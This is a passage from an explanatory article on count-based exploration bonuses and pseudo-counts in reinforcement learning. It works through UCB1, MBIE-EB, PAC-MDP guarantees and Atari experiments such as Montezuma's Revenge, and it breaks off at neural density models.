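# Count-based exploration bonuses and low-density goal selection in reinforcement learning

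## Background: sparse rewards and the problem of exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. It works well when reward comes often. When reward is rare, the agent has almost nothing to learn from and needs some other reason to try new things. Count-based exploration bonuses and low-density goal selection both direct the agent towards states it has seldom visited. A count-based bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching these states, while low-density goal selection sets them as goals for the agent to practise reaching.

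### States, actions and returns

At each discrete time step, the agent is in a *state* s, such as a position in a maze or the picture on a game screen, and picks an *action* a. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and a new state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) make up one *transition*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which can assign each state a single action or probabilities over several actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an ending state, such as a single game.

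Most of the theory assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent can see the whole state. Real tasks often break the second assumption. As Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and two different places can look the same.

The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

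$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. If γ were 0, only the next reward would matter to the agent.

A *value function* V(s) gives the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The version that matters most here is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with good Q estimates can act well simply by taking the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard method, improves the estimates after each transition by this rule:

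$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Murphy gives an example with three cells in a row, a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9, η = 1, and every estimate starting at zero. The first time the agent steps off the end, the estimate for that step becomes 1. The next time it moves from the middle cell to the last one, the estimate for that move becomes 0.9. One episode later, the estimate for moving from the first cell to the middle one becomes 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward one cell at a time. Before the first reward, every term in the bracket is zero, so the agent learns nothing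 however long it moves around.

Q-learning can use transitions from any source, including the agent's own older behaviour, so agents commonly keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they sample in random batches for learning. In the Atari video-game experiments in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), the buffer held the latest million transitions, and the agent used each one eight times on average.

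The same terms now apply to training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the full response as the episode, with a reward that typically comes only at the end.

### Exploring and exploiting

Much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning comes from the agent gathering its own data. An agent that sees only a small part of its environment will settle for the best of what it has seen, but if it keeps exploring unfamiliar parts, it gives up reward it already knows how to get. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) call this exploration-exploitation trade-off a crucial open problem of the field.

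The simplest way to explore is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks an action at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the higher-valued action with probability 0.95 (0.9 plus half of 0.1) and the other with probability 0.05. These probabilities are the same whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9, and whether the agent has visited the state ten thousand times or has just entered it for the first time. Amin and colleagues use an older term, *undirected* exploration, for methods of this kind, because the random choices don't use any knowledge of what the agent has explored. *Directed* methods, such as count-based bonuses, do use that knowledge.

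Epsilon-greedy exploration also tends to lack a consistent direction. Each random choice is independent of the one before, so the agent may step left, then right, then left again, which Murphy calls "dithering".

In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) call methods like epsilon-greedy "myopic" because they mostly sample close to the agent's current policy, but observe that practitioners often choose them anyway. These methods are easy to program and do well on many problems of practical interest, and nobody knew how to run the theoretically safer alternatives efficiently with large neural networks.

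Epsilon-greedy has a performance guarantee in the simplest setting, a *bandit* problem, where the agent makes the same choice repeatedly, such as which slot machine to play. Performance is usually measured by regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) puts the regret of epsilon-greedy after T rounds on the order of T^(2/3), compared with √T for better methods. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000 over a million rounds. The agent still learns in this setting, but epsilon-greedy does much worse when the agent has to make several choices in sequence before receiving any reward.

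### Twenty right choices in a row

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero for almost every state and action. For example, a corridor might have twenty cells with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next cell, and the wrong one ends the episode and returns it to the start. The twentieth correct action in a row earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. Schaul and colleagues call this environment Blind Cliffwalk, and theorists call close relatives of it "combination locks".

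An agent that acts at random chooses correctly in all twenty cells with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Half of its attempts end in the first cell, and about one in a thousand gets past the tenth. Attempts last only two choices on average, so the agent makes about two million choices on average before its first reward. After 1,048,576 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that it has never succeeded. Adding ten cells would raise the expected number of attempts to about a billion. Offering four actions in each of the original twenty cells, with only one of them right, would raise it to about a trillion.

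Epsilon-greedy does not shorten the wait, since the agent's estimates don't yet favour any action. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains that in a similar lock, estimates that start at zero all stay at zero until the agent happens to complete the whole opening sequence. If ties are broken at random, an epsilon-greedy agent therefore acts at random until then. A fixed rule for ties can be worse. If the program always picks the first action on its list, and that action is right in ten of the twenty cells, then with ε = 0.1 the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, or about one attempt in 17 trillion.

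All of this difficulty lies in finding the reward. Once the agent has correct estimates for the whole corridor, the same epsilon-greedy rule takes it to the end in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), despite random slips. Learning those estimates after a first success is still a problem, though a smaller one. In a buffer like the one above, the agent would sample the single rewarded transition about eight times before newer failures replaced it, and the value would have to propagate back through nineteen more cells.

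Two changes to the corridor show what makes it difficult. If every right choice earns a small reward, the agent learns the right action in each cell after a couple of tries and masters the whole corridor in fewer than a hundred attempts on average. If the only reward is at the far end, but a wrong choice just moves the agent back one cell, or leaves it in place in the first cell, a random walker reaches the end easily, in 420 steps on average, even though the reward is as sparse as in the original corridor.

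So random exploration can work when rewards are sparse, but it fails when reaching the reward takes a sequence of actions that it almost never completes. The guarantees of Dann and colleagues similarly show that a myopic method's performance depends on both the rewards and the way actions lead from state to state, and that the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with episode length only in the worst case. Schaul and colleagues also made their corridor harder by designing it so that learning the right action in one cell gives no hint about the next, whereas in most real tasks similar situations call for similar actions.

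### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard hard case, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is less artificial. In this 1984 platform game, the player moves a character through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding enemies and traps. In the Atari version that researchers use, the first reward is for a key in the first room. To get it, the character has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five stages. If each stage had a one in ten chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be one in 100,000. They give a figure of about one reward in every half a million steps of uniformly random play.

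That reward is only the first. More rooms lie beyond the key, each requiring its own sequence of precise moves, and a mistake in any of them can lose the agent a life. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares the game with a corridor like the one above. In both, an agent that has just started training sees a similar pattern of returns, which gives it little basis for telling one policy from another.

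Sparse rewards are often also misleading, which is a separate problem. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* calls tasks "deceptive" when pursuing short-term reward leads an agent to learn the wrong behavior. Its example is *Pitfall*, another Atari game, where moving around mostly brings small penalties for hitting things. Most algorithms therefore learn to stand still and never find the treasure.

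### Paying for rarity and practising it

If the task pays too seldom, the agent can pay itself. The reward that comes from the task is the *extrinsic reward*. An *intrinsic reward* is one the agent computes from its own experience. The usual way to combine them, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) states it, is a weighted sum at each step t:

$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$$

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. The agent learns from the total as it would from any other reward. An intrinsic reward that makes little-known states or actions more attractive to the agent is called an *exploration bonus*.

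In the corridor example, suppose the intrinsic reward is 1 the first time the agent enters a cell and shrinks with each further visit (in the classic form, it is 1/√n on the nth visit). With β = 0.1, the first time the agent moves from the seventh cell to the eighth, the task reward is 0 but the total reward is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This immediate reward reinforces the right choice. The bonus makes a corridor with one distant reward much more like the corridor with a reward at every step.

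A count-based bonus for a cell shrinks each time the agent visits it, so the agent has to learn value estimates for a reward that keeps changing. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this its main objection to training on such bonuses, and describes systematic exploration under sparse reward as still "poorly understood". *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises another objection, that a bonus often changes the agent's objective, which can lead it to learn a policy that is not optimal for the task.

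The other use of rarity is to choose which goals the agent practises. The agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which is told a goal and tries to reach it, and it practises the rarest goals it has already achieved. After a hundred random attempts at the corridor, the agent has probably got as far as the sixth or seventh cell, and only once or twice, so that cell becomes its practice goal. Once it can get there reliably, a single random action has an even chance of taking it one cell further, and the new cell becomes the next goal. Each extra cell then takes a modest amount of practice, whereas under random action it doubles the length of the whole search.

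A *curriculum* is a sequence of practice tasks in which each task prepares the learner for the next. Salimans and Chen build one from a recording of a human player. Their agent starts in front of the key, then halfway up the ladder that leads to it, then progressively further back. For a corridor of N cells, they expect the amount of training needed to grow with N² instead of 2ᴺ, so for twenty cells it would be in the hundreds rather than around a million. But their method needs the recording and a game that a program can restart from any point. Low-density goal selection orders tasks using the agent's own history, without a teacher.

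The corridor is an easy case for both count-based bonuses and low-density goal selection because it has only one direction to explore, so a rarely seen cell is always nearer the reward. In a building with a thousand side rooms, most rarely seen places don't lead to the reward, but an agent that seeks out such places will try to visit them all.

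## Visit counts and the square-root bonus

An agent that tries everything rare wastes most of its effort, so it needs a way to decide how much a rarely tried option deserves another try. Count-based methods rely on *optimism under uncertainty*, which means the agent treats every option as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. If the option is that good, the agent gets a high reward by choosing it. If it isn't, the new results lower the estimate and the agent tries other options. A pessimistic agent can't correct its errors this way, because it stops choosing an option it underestimates and never collects the results that would raise the estimate.

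### Upper confidence bounds

In a bandit problem, the agent can put an interval around each machine's observed average payoff that very probably contains the true mean, and then play the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why this works. If the chosen machine's interval is narrow, its mean must be close to the best available. If the interval is wide, the machine may or may not be good, so it makes sense to play it and find out.

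The best-known rule of this kind is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The agent plays each machine once and from then on picks the machine i with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_i}}$$

Here x̄ᵢ is the machine's average reward, Nᵢ is the number of times the agent has played it, and t is the total number of plays so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because ln t keeps growing, the agent eventually returns to any machine it has neglected.

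The square root comes from the Hoeffding bound. For N independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by c or more is at most e^(−2Nc²). For this bound to stay constant as N grows, c must shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving c takes four times as many rewards. At 95% confidence, the true mean is within 0.68 of the average after four rewards and within 0.14 after a hundred.

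Auer and colleagues prove that if a machine's mean payoff is Δ below the best, UCB1 plays it at most 8 ln n/Δ² times in n plays, on average, plus a small constant. If one machine pays 0.9 on average and another 0.6, the bound is about 1,030 of the first 100,000 plays. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would choose the worse machine about 5,000 times, and the number would keep growing in proportion to n. Logarithmic growth is the best any rule can achieve. In their experiments, epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε nearly always did best when they tuned it to the problem, but did much worse when they didn't.

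### Two actions, one bonus

The simplest count-based bonus drops the logarithm and uses a fixed weight β, so each action's score is its estimate plus β/√N, where N is the number of times the action has been tried. Suppose β = 0.5. Action A has an estimate of 0.5 after 100 visits and scores 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. Action B has an estimate of 0.4 after 4 visits and scores 0.4 + 0.5/2 = 0.65. The agent tries B, although A has the higher estimate.

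If B's estimate stays at 0.4, the agent keeps choosing B until it has 12 visits. At 11 visits B still scores 0.551, and at 12 its score drops to 0.544, just below A's. By then the agent has tried B eight more times. If B's true mean were 0.6, those tries would probably have raised its estimate, and the agent would have found the better action.

A's bonus shrinks too, so B gets another try once A's count reaches 128. These retries end once B has 25 visits, because its bonus is then 0.1 and its score 0.5, which A's score always exceeds. With the same numbers, UCB1 would stay with B until B's count reached 58, and would keep returning to it after that.

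### Adding the bonus to a plan

In a task with many states, an action matters for where it leads as well as for what it pays. Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) builds a model of the environment from its counts, and chooses each action by solving

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}\Big]$$

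R̂(s, a) is the average reward the agent has received for taking action a in state s. T̂(s′ | s, a) is the share of those tries that led to state s′. The sum is therefore the estimated expected value of the next state, and γ discounts it. N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and β/√N(s, a) is the exploration bonus. The maximum picks the action with the highest total. An action the agent has never tried gets the value 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn when no reward exceeds 1.

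Because V appears on both sides, the value of a state includes bonuses that the agent could collect much later. In the corridor of twenty cells, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, suppose the agent has tried both actions a hundred times in each of the first two cells, has never seen a reward, and has one untried action left in the third cell. That action is worth 10. The right action in the second cell is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 = 9.05, and the right action in the first cell is worth 0.9 × 9.05 + 0.05 = 8.2. The wrong action in the first cell ends the episode and is worth 0.05. The agent therefore goes straight to the third cell and takes the untried action.

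With these settings, the agent never repeats a wrong action before it finds the reward. It fails at most once for each of the twenty cells, so it succeeds by the twenty-first attempt. Acting randomly takes about a million attempts. The corridor is a favorable case for the method because a single try reveals everything about an action. Where outcomes are random, the agent has to try each action many times.

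### How large the bonus has to be

The agent's estimates of rewards and of transitions can both be wrong, yet MBIE-EB has only one bonus. Strehl and Littman justify this by looking at the quantity r + γV\*(s′), where V\* is the value of a state under the best possible policy. Each try of an action produces one such number, between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the mean of these numbers is exactly the action's true optimal value. The Hoeffding bound applies to them just as it does to a slot machine's payoffs, with a wider range. The probability that their average over N tries falls short by β/√N or more is at most

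$$e^{-2\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

N has cancelled out, so the same β works at every count. The agent needs the estimate to hold for every state and action and at every count up to a cap m, beyond which the algorithm ignores new data. Splitting a total failure probability of δ/2 among all these cases gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|m/\delta)}{2}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With this β, every value the agent computes is at least as high as the true optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

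For the corridor, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, β is about 27, more than fifty times the value in the examples above. An action tried a hundred times would still have a bonus of 2.7, well above the only reward in the task.

### What PAC-MDP guarantees

This level of optimism gives MBIE-EB a guarantee called PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". A Markov decision process is a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A time step is bad if the agent's policy at that step would earn over ε less than the best policy would from the same state. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of bad steps and the computation per step both stay below some polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Acting randomly in the corridor is not PAC-MDP, because each extra cell doubles the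 length of the search.

The proof considers two cases. An optimistic agent's policy may have a fair chance of soon reaching an action it has tried fewer than m times. That can't happen indefinitely, because there are only |S| × |A| state-action pairs and each needs only m tries. Otherwise, the policy stays where the model is accurate, so its computed value is nearly right. Since that value is also at least as high as the optimum, the policy must be close to optimal.

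The guarantee does not limit when the bad steps occur, so an agent can act well for a long time, then enter a new region and start making mistakes again. Nor does it require the agent to recognize when it has found a good policy. Because each comparison starts from the agent's current state, an agent can meet the guarantee even if an early mistake permanently shuts it out of the best part of the environment.

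The bound is also very large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). For the twenty-cell corridor with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 800 billion steps, whereas an agent acting at random finds the reward in about two million. The bound therefore shows how the number of steps grows with the size of the task, but gives very little indication of how long an agent will take in practice.

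Strehl and Littman tried a range of β values in their experiments instead of using the theoretical one, and reported the best, which were 0.4 and 0.8 times the largest reward. One of their test tasks, RiverSwim, has six states in a row. Swimming left with the current always works and earns 5 at the left bank, while swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is but earns 10,000 at the far end. MBIE-EB and the other directed exploration methods they tested found the large reward. In the pair's earlier work, a similar agent with epsilon-greedy exploration had failed to learn the task quickly. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) points out that PAC-MDP algorithms tend to explore too much for too long, and that the common practice of tuning their parameters to avoid this means they are no longer PAC-MDP.

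### A bonus that shrinks faster

A bonus that falls as 1/N encourages less exploration than the square-root bonus, but Kolter and Ng (2009) proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that it can't give the same guarantee. Their theorem covers every bonus that stays below β/Nᵖ for some constant β and some p greater than 1/2. For each such bonus, there is a task in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent stays measurably worse than optimal for an unlimited number of steps.

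Their counterexample has two actions. The risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while the safe one gives a fixed, known reward slightly below 3/4. Suppose the bonus is 5/N and the safe reward is 0.741. After 534 tries of the risky action, the standard deviation of its average reward is about 0.019, but the bonus is only 0.009. There is roughly a 16% chance that the average plus the bonus is then below 0.741, which makes the agent switch to the safe action. It learns nothing new from that action, so it never switches back. A larger β only postpones the problem, because chance errors in an average shrink as 1/√N and any bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to cover them. A bonus of 5/√N would be 0.216 at the same point, more than eleven standard deviations.

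Yet the same paper proposes such a bonus, β/(1 + N), and proves that it works well by another standard, closeness to the Bayes-optimal policy. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how its environment might behave, and revises them as evidence comes in. The Bayes-optimal policy earns the most reward on average over the next H steps given those probabilities, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. Computing it exactly is nearly always infeasible. Kolter and Ng show that an agent using their bonus, with β = 2H² and the prior included in N as if it were earlier visits, comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy's expected reward on all but a polynomial number of steps.

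Both results hold because they compare the agent with different policies. PAC-MDP compares it with the best policy for its actual environment, which an ideal learner with the same evidence might not find either. After a run of bad outcomes from the risky action, the Bayes-optimal policy may also stop trying it, because the evidence so far suggests that further tries would reduce expected reward over the next H steps. Kolter and Ng note that the Bayes-optimal policy is itself not PAC-MDP, so an agent that imitates it closely will occasionally make the same permanent mistakes.

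The two rates of decline also measure different quantities. The distance between an estimate and the truth shrinks as 1/√N, while the amount one more observation can change the estimate shrinks as 1/N. An agent deciding whether another try is worthwhile needs the second quantity. In the example with actions A and B, a bonus of 0.5/(1 + N) gives A a score of 0.505 and B a score of 0.5, so the agent does not choose B. If B's true mean is 0.6, this is a permanent error, though the decision was reasonable if the prior made such a high mean very unlikely.

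*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) cites Kolter and Ng as showing that the inverse square root is optimal. That is true of the worst-case guarantee, but too strong as a general claim. On a five-state chain, Kolter and Ng's bonus earned more than MBIE-EB's over 5,000 steps, with the best β for each. Kolter and Ng warn that the test is tiny, and add that even their worst case involves only a small loss, which is 0.009 per step in the counterexample above.

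### Thresholds, variances and learning without a model

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is an older method that uses counts without a gradual bonus. The agent starts by assuming that every action in every state returns the highest possible reward. Once it has tried an action m times in a state, that action counts as known and the agent's model switches to the observed averages. If m is 5, the agent tries action B above once more and then never chooses it over A again. If m is 50, it tries B 46 more times, however low the rewards are.

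R-MAX has about the same worst-case bound as MBIE-EB but performs worse in practice because of its hard threshold. Strehl and Littman tested both on SixArms, where each of six arms has its own probability of leading to a room with its own reward. With a low threshold, R-MAX settled too early on an inferior arm, and with a high one, it wasted many tries on clearly bad arms that MBIE-EB quickly ruled out. Rao and Whiteson add that R-MAX explores each new state at random until it has enough data there, and that the original form of MBIE needs careful tuning.

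Later work aimed at low regret. Azar, Osband and Munos introduced the algorithm UCBVI in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It plans with a bonus much as MBIE-EB does, but in its stronger version the size of the bonus depends on how much the value of the next state has varied. In the form given by Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, the main part is

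$$\sqrt{\frac{4L\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))}{N(s,a)}}$$

where L is a logarithmic factor. If an action has always led to the same state, the variance is zero and this part vanishes, which leaves only smaller corrections. A noisy action keeps its 1/√N bonus. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in all, the regret grows as √(HSAT). That matches the best possible rate, apart from logarithms, once T is large enough. A simpler bonus that ignores the variance loses a factor of √H.

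Constants also affect regret. Drago and colleagues cut the algorithm's regret on RiverSwim almost in half by tightening them. A newer algorithm, MVP, has the best possible rate for every T, but its constants are much larger, and its regret in the same test was still growing linearly when the run ended.

Q-learning can use a count bonus without any model. In the version that *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* analyses, the agent updates its estimate on the t-th visit to a state and action by

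$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_t\,[\,r + V(s') + b_t\,]$$

The bonus bₜ is proportional to √(H³/t), up to a logarithmic factor, and the step size αₜ is (H + 1)/(H + t). With H = 10, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. The larger weight lets the agent discard its over-optimistic early estimates. Without it, the regret could grow exponentially with H. With a variance-based bonus, the regret is √H times that of the best model-based methods.

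*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for tasks small enough to store in a table, model-based methods use data as efficiently as possible, even when data are very scarce. It is still unknown whether a model-free method can match them in every case while using less memory.

### Before the visit or after it

MBIE-EB and UCBVI calculate the effect of their bonuses before the agent moves. In the corridor, the untried action in the third cell already made the right choice in the first cell worth 8.2. Calculating these effects in advance requires a model of the whole environment, which must be solved again whenever it changes. Tang and colleagues call this practical only for small, finite sets of states.

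Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate values or choose actions, usually works without such a model. The agent receives a state's bonus only when it enters that state, so something other than that bonus must lead it there the first time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent therefore still needs undirected exploration at the start, and that the bonus spreads to earlier states only as fast as the agent learns from its own runs. The bonus also shrinks with further visits while the agent is still learning.

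An agent may have entered a room a thousand times without ever opening one of its doors. Under MBIE-EB, opening that door has the highest value the model allows, so the agent will cross the building to do it. An agent that gets its bonus only on arrival has no such reason to return, because the room now gives almost no bonus and the agent has never received one for what is behind the door. It will open the door only if it is already in the room and happens to pick that action. Counting actions as well as states doesn't solve this, because the agent still has to take the action before it receives the bonus. Tang and colleagues tried both kinds of count and found no significant difference, possibly because their policies were random enough to try most actions in a new state.

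Optimistic Q-learning gets some of the benefit of planning by starting every estimate at the highest possible return. This works in a table, where the estimate for an action stays high until the agent tries it. But in a neural network, learning about one state also changes the estimates for states the agent has never seen. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) tested a form of optimistic initialization on five hard Atari games. It helped in *Freeway* and did about as well as the standard agent in the other four.

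The bonus, whether it comes before or after the visit, is useful only if the count N distinguishes familiar states from new ones. In a game where the state is the picture on the screen, exact repeats are so rare that nearly every count is zero or one, and nearly every state earns the same bonus. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate that also rises when the agent sees similar states.

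## Pseudo-counts: counting states that never recur

Exact repeats are also rare outside video games. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that a microscopic change in a robot's position or angle alters the values in its camera image and so creates a new state. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the probability of visiting the same state twice in a continuous space can be zero. With exact counts, a robot would get the same bonus for a room it has crossed a thousand times as for a new one.

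### Deriving the pseudo-count

Bellemare and colleagues derive the pseudo-count from a density model, which estimates how probable each state is from the states seen so far. Let p be the probability the model assigns to a state, and p′ the probability it assigns to the same state after training on one more occurrence of it.

If the model were a plain table of visit counts, with N visits to the state out of n visits in total, p would be N/n and p′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues require the same two equations to hold for any density model:

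$$p = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad p' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

N̂ is the pseudo-count and n̂ is the pseudo-count total, which need not equal the number of states the agent has actually seen. Putting N̂ = pn̂ into the equation for p′ gives p′(n̂ + 1) = pn̂ + 1, so n̂ = (1 − p′)/(p′ − p). Multiplying by p gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

Suppose p = 0.02. If one more sighting raises the probability to 0.03, N̂ is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94. If it raises the probability only to 0.0201, N̂ is 0.02 × 0.9799/0.0001, or about 196. Two states with the same density can therefore differ greatly in familiarity. In a table of visit counts, a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 would correspond to about two visits out of 97, and a rise to 0.0201 to about 196 out of 9,800.

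The bonus that Bellemare and colleagues use is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}}$$

This gives a bonus of 0.036 for the state with a pseudo-count of 1.94 and 0.0036 for the state with a pseudo-count of 196. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite for a new state, whose bonus is 0.5.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the formula to a simple model with four possible observations, each of which starts with a count of one. If the agent has seen one of them three times in ten steps, p is 4/14 and p′ is 5/15. The pseudo-count is then exactly 4, the three actual sightings plus the initial count of one.

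The formula works only if seeing a state makes it more probable under the model, a property that Bellemare and colleagues call *learning-positive*. If the probability doesn't change, the pseudo-count is infinite, and if it falls, the pseudo-count is negative.

### Prediction gain and information gain

The rise from p to p′ also measures how much the model has learned from the state. Bellemare and colleagues define the *prediction gain* as PG = ln p′ − ln p, and show that N̂ is approximately 1/(e^PG − 1). In the two examples, the prediction gains are 0.405 and 0.005, and the approximation gives pseudo-counts of 2 and 200.

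*Information gain* is an older measure of learning. It applies when the density model is a weighted mixture of several candidate models. Each observation shifts the weights towards the candidates that gave it a higher probability, and the information gain is the size of this shift (formally, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old weights and the new ones). If all the candidates are learning-positive, then

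$$\mathrm{IG} \le \mathrm{PG} \le \frac{1}{\hat{N}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{PG} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat{N}}}$$

A bonus of 1/√N̂ is therefore never smaller than the information gain, and for familiar states it is much larger. At a pseudo-count of 196, the prediction gain is 0.005 and 1/√N̂ is 0.071, about fourteen times as large.

Kolter and Ng's theorem applies to any bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N, so in a tabular task, an agent that gets only its immediate information gain as a bonus explores too little to be PAC-MDP. Bellemare and colleagues compared the bonuses on 60 Atari games. Prediction gain did well early in training, but the square-root bonus was ahead after 200 million frames. A bonus of 1/N̂ did poorly, possibly because it shrinks too abruptly.

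### When pseudo-counts track real counts

Whether pseudo-counts grow in proportion to real counts depends on the density model. Let μ be the fraction of all visits that go to a particular state in the long run. Let r be the ratio of the model's probability for that state to its actual frequency, and let ṙ be the ratio of the increase in the model's probability after one more visit to the increase in the actual frequency. Bellemare and colleagues prove that if both ratios settle down to limits, and ṙ is above zero, then

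$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} \to \frac{r}{\dot{r}} \cdot \frac{1-\mu r}{1-\mu}$$

If both ratios are 1, the pseudo-count matches the real count in the long run. Otherwise it settles at a fixed multiple of the real count, and this multiple can differ from state to state.

A model can have the right probabilities and still give the wrong counts, because it learns at the wrong speed. If a model moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation, its pseudo-count for a state with probability p is p(1 − α)/α. If α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of observations, this is close to the real count. If α shrinks as n^(−2/3), the probabilities still become correct, but a state that makes up 2% of a million observations has a pseudo-count of about 200 instead of 20,000. If α stays fixed at 0.001, that state's pseudo-count stays near 20 however many times the agent visits it.

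### Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge

For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues used a simple density model called context tree switching (CTS). They shrank each screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. The model predicts each pixel from a few neighbours that come before it, then multiplies the pixel probabilities to get the probability of the whole screen. A screen with familiar objects in a new arrangement can get a fairly high probability because most of its small patches are familiar.

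One test of the counts used *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The program waited for 250,000 frames, walked up the screen for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly linearly with further crossings, even though the cars were in many different positions. It also rose slightly during the second waiting phase, when the chicken never reached the top, because screens with the chicken waiting share features with screens where it has reached the top.

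By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly, but both were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them was wrong. A different β can compensate for a factor common to both counts. The wrong ratio does distort the bonus, but the ranking matters most for exploration.

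In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a deep Q-learning agent with the bonus visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, while the same agent without it visited two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any previously published result. One run consistently scored 6,600. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that to finish the level, the player must collect three of the four keys and save two of them until near the end, as well as pass through at least 15 rooms.

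More recent methods explore the game thoroughly. The tree search in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* found a previously unknown bug. If the character touches a certain platform while carrying a key, it loses the key and gets a reward. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so an agent can repeat this forever.

### A neural density model

CTS is a weak model of images, so *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a small version of PixelCNN. This neural network predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, in order from the top left to the bottom right.

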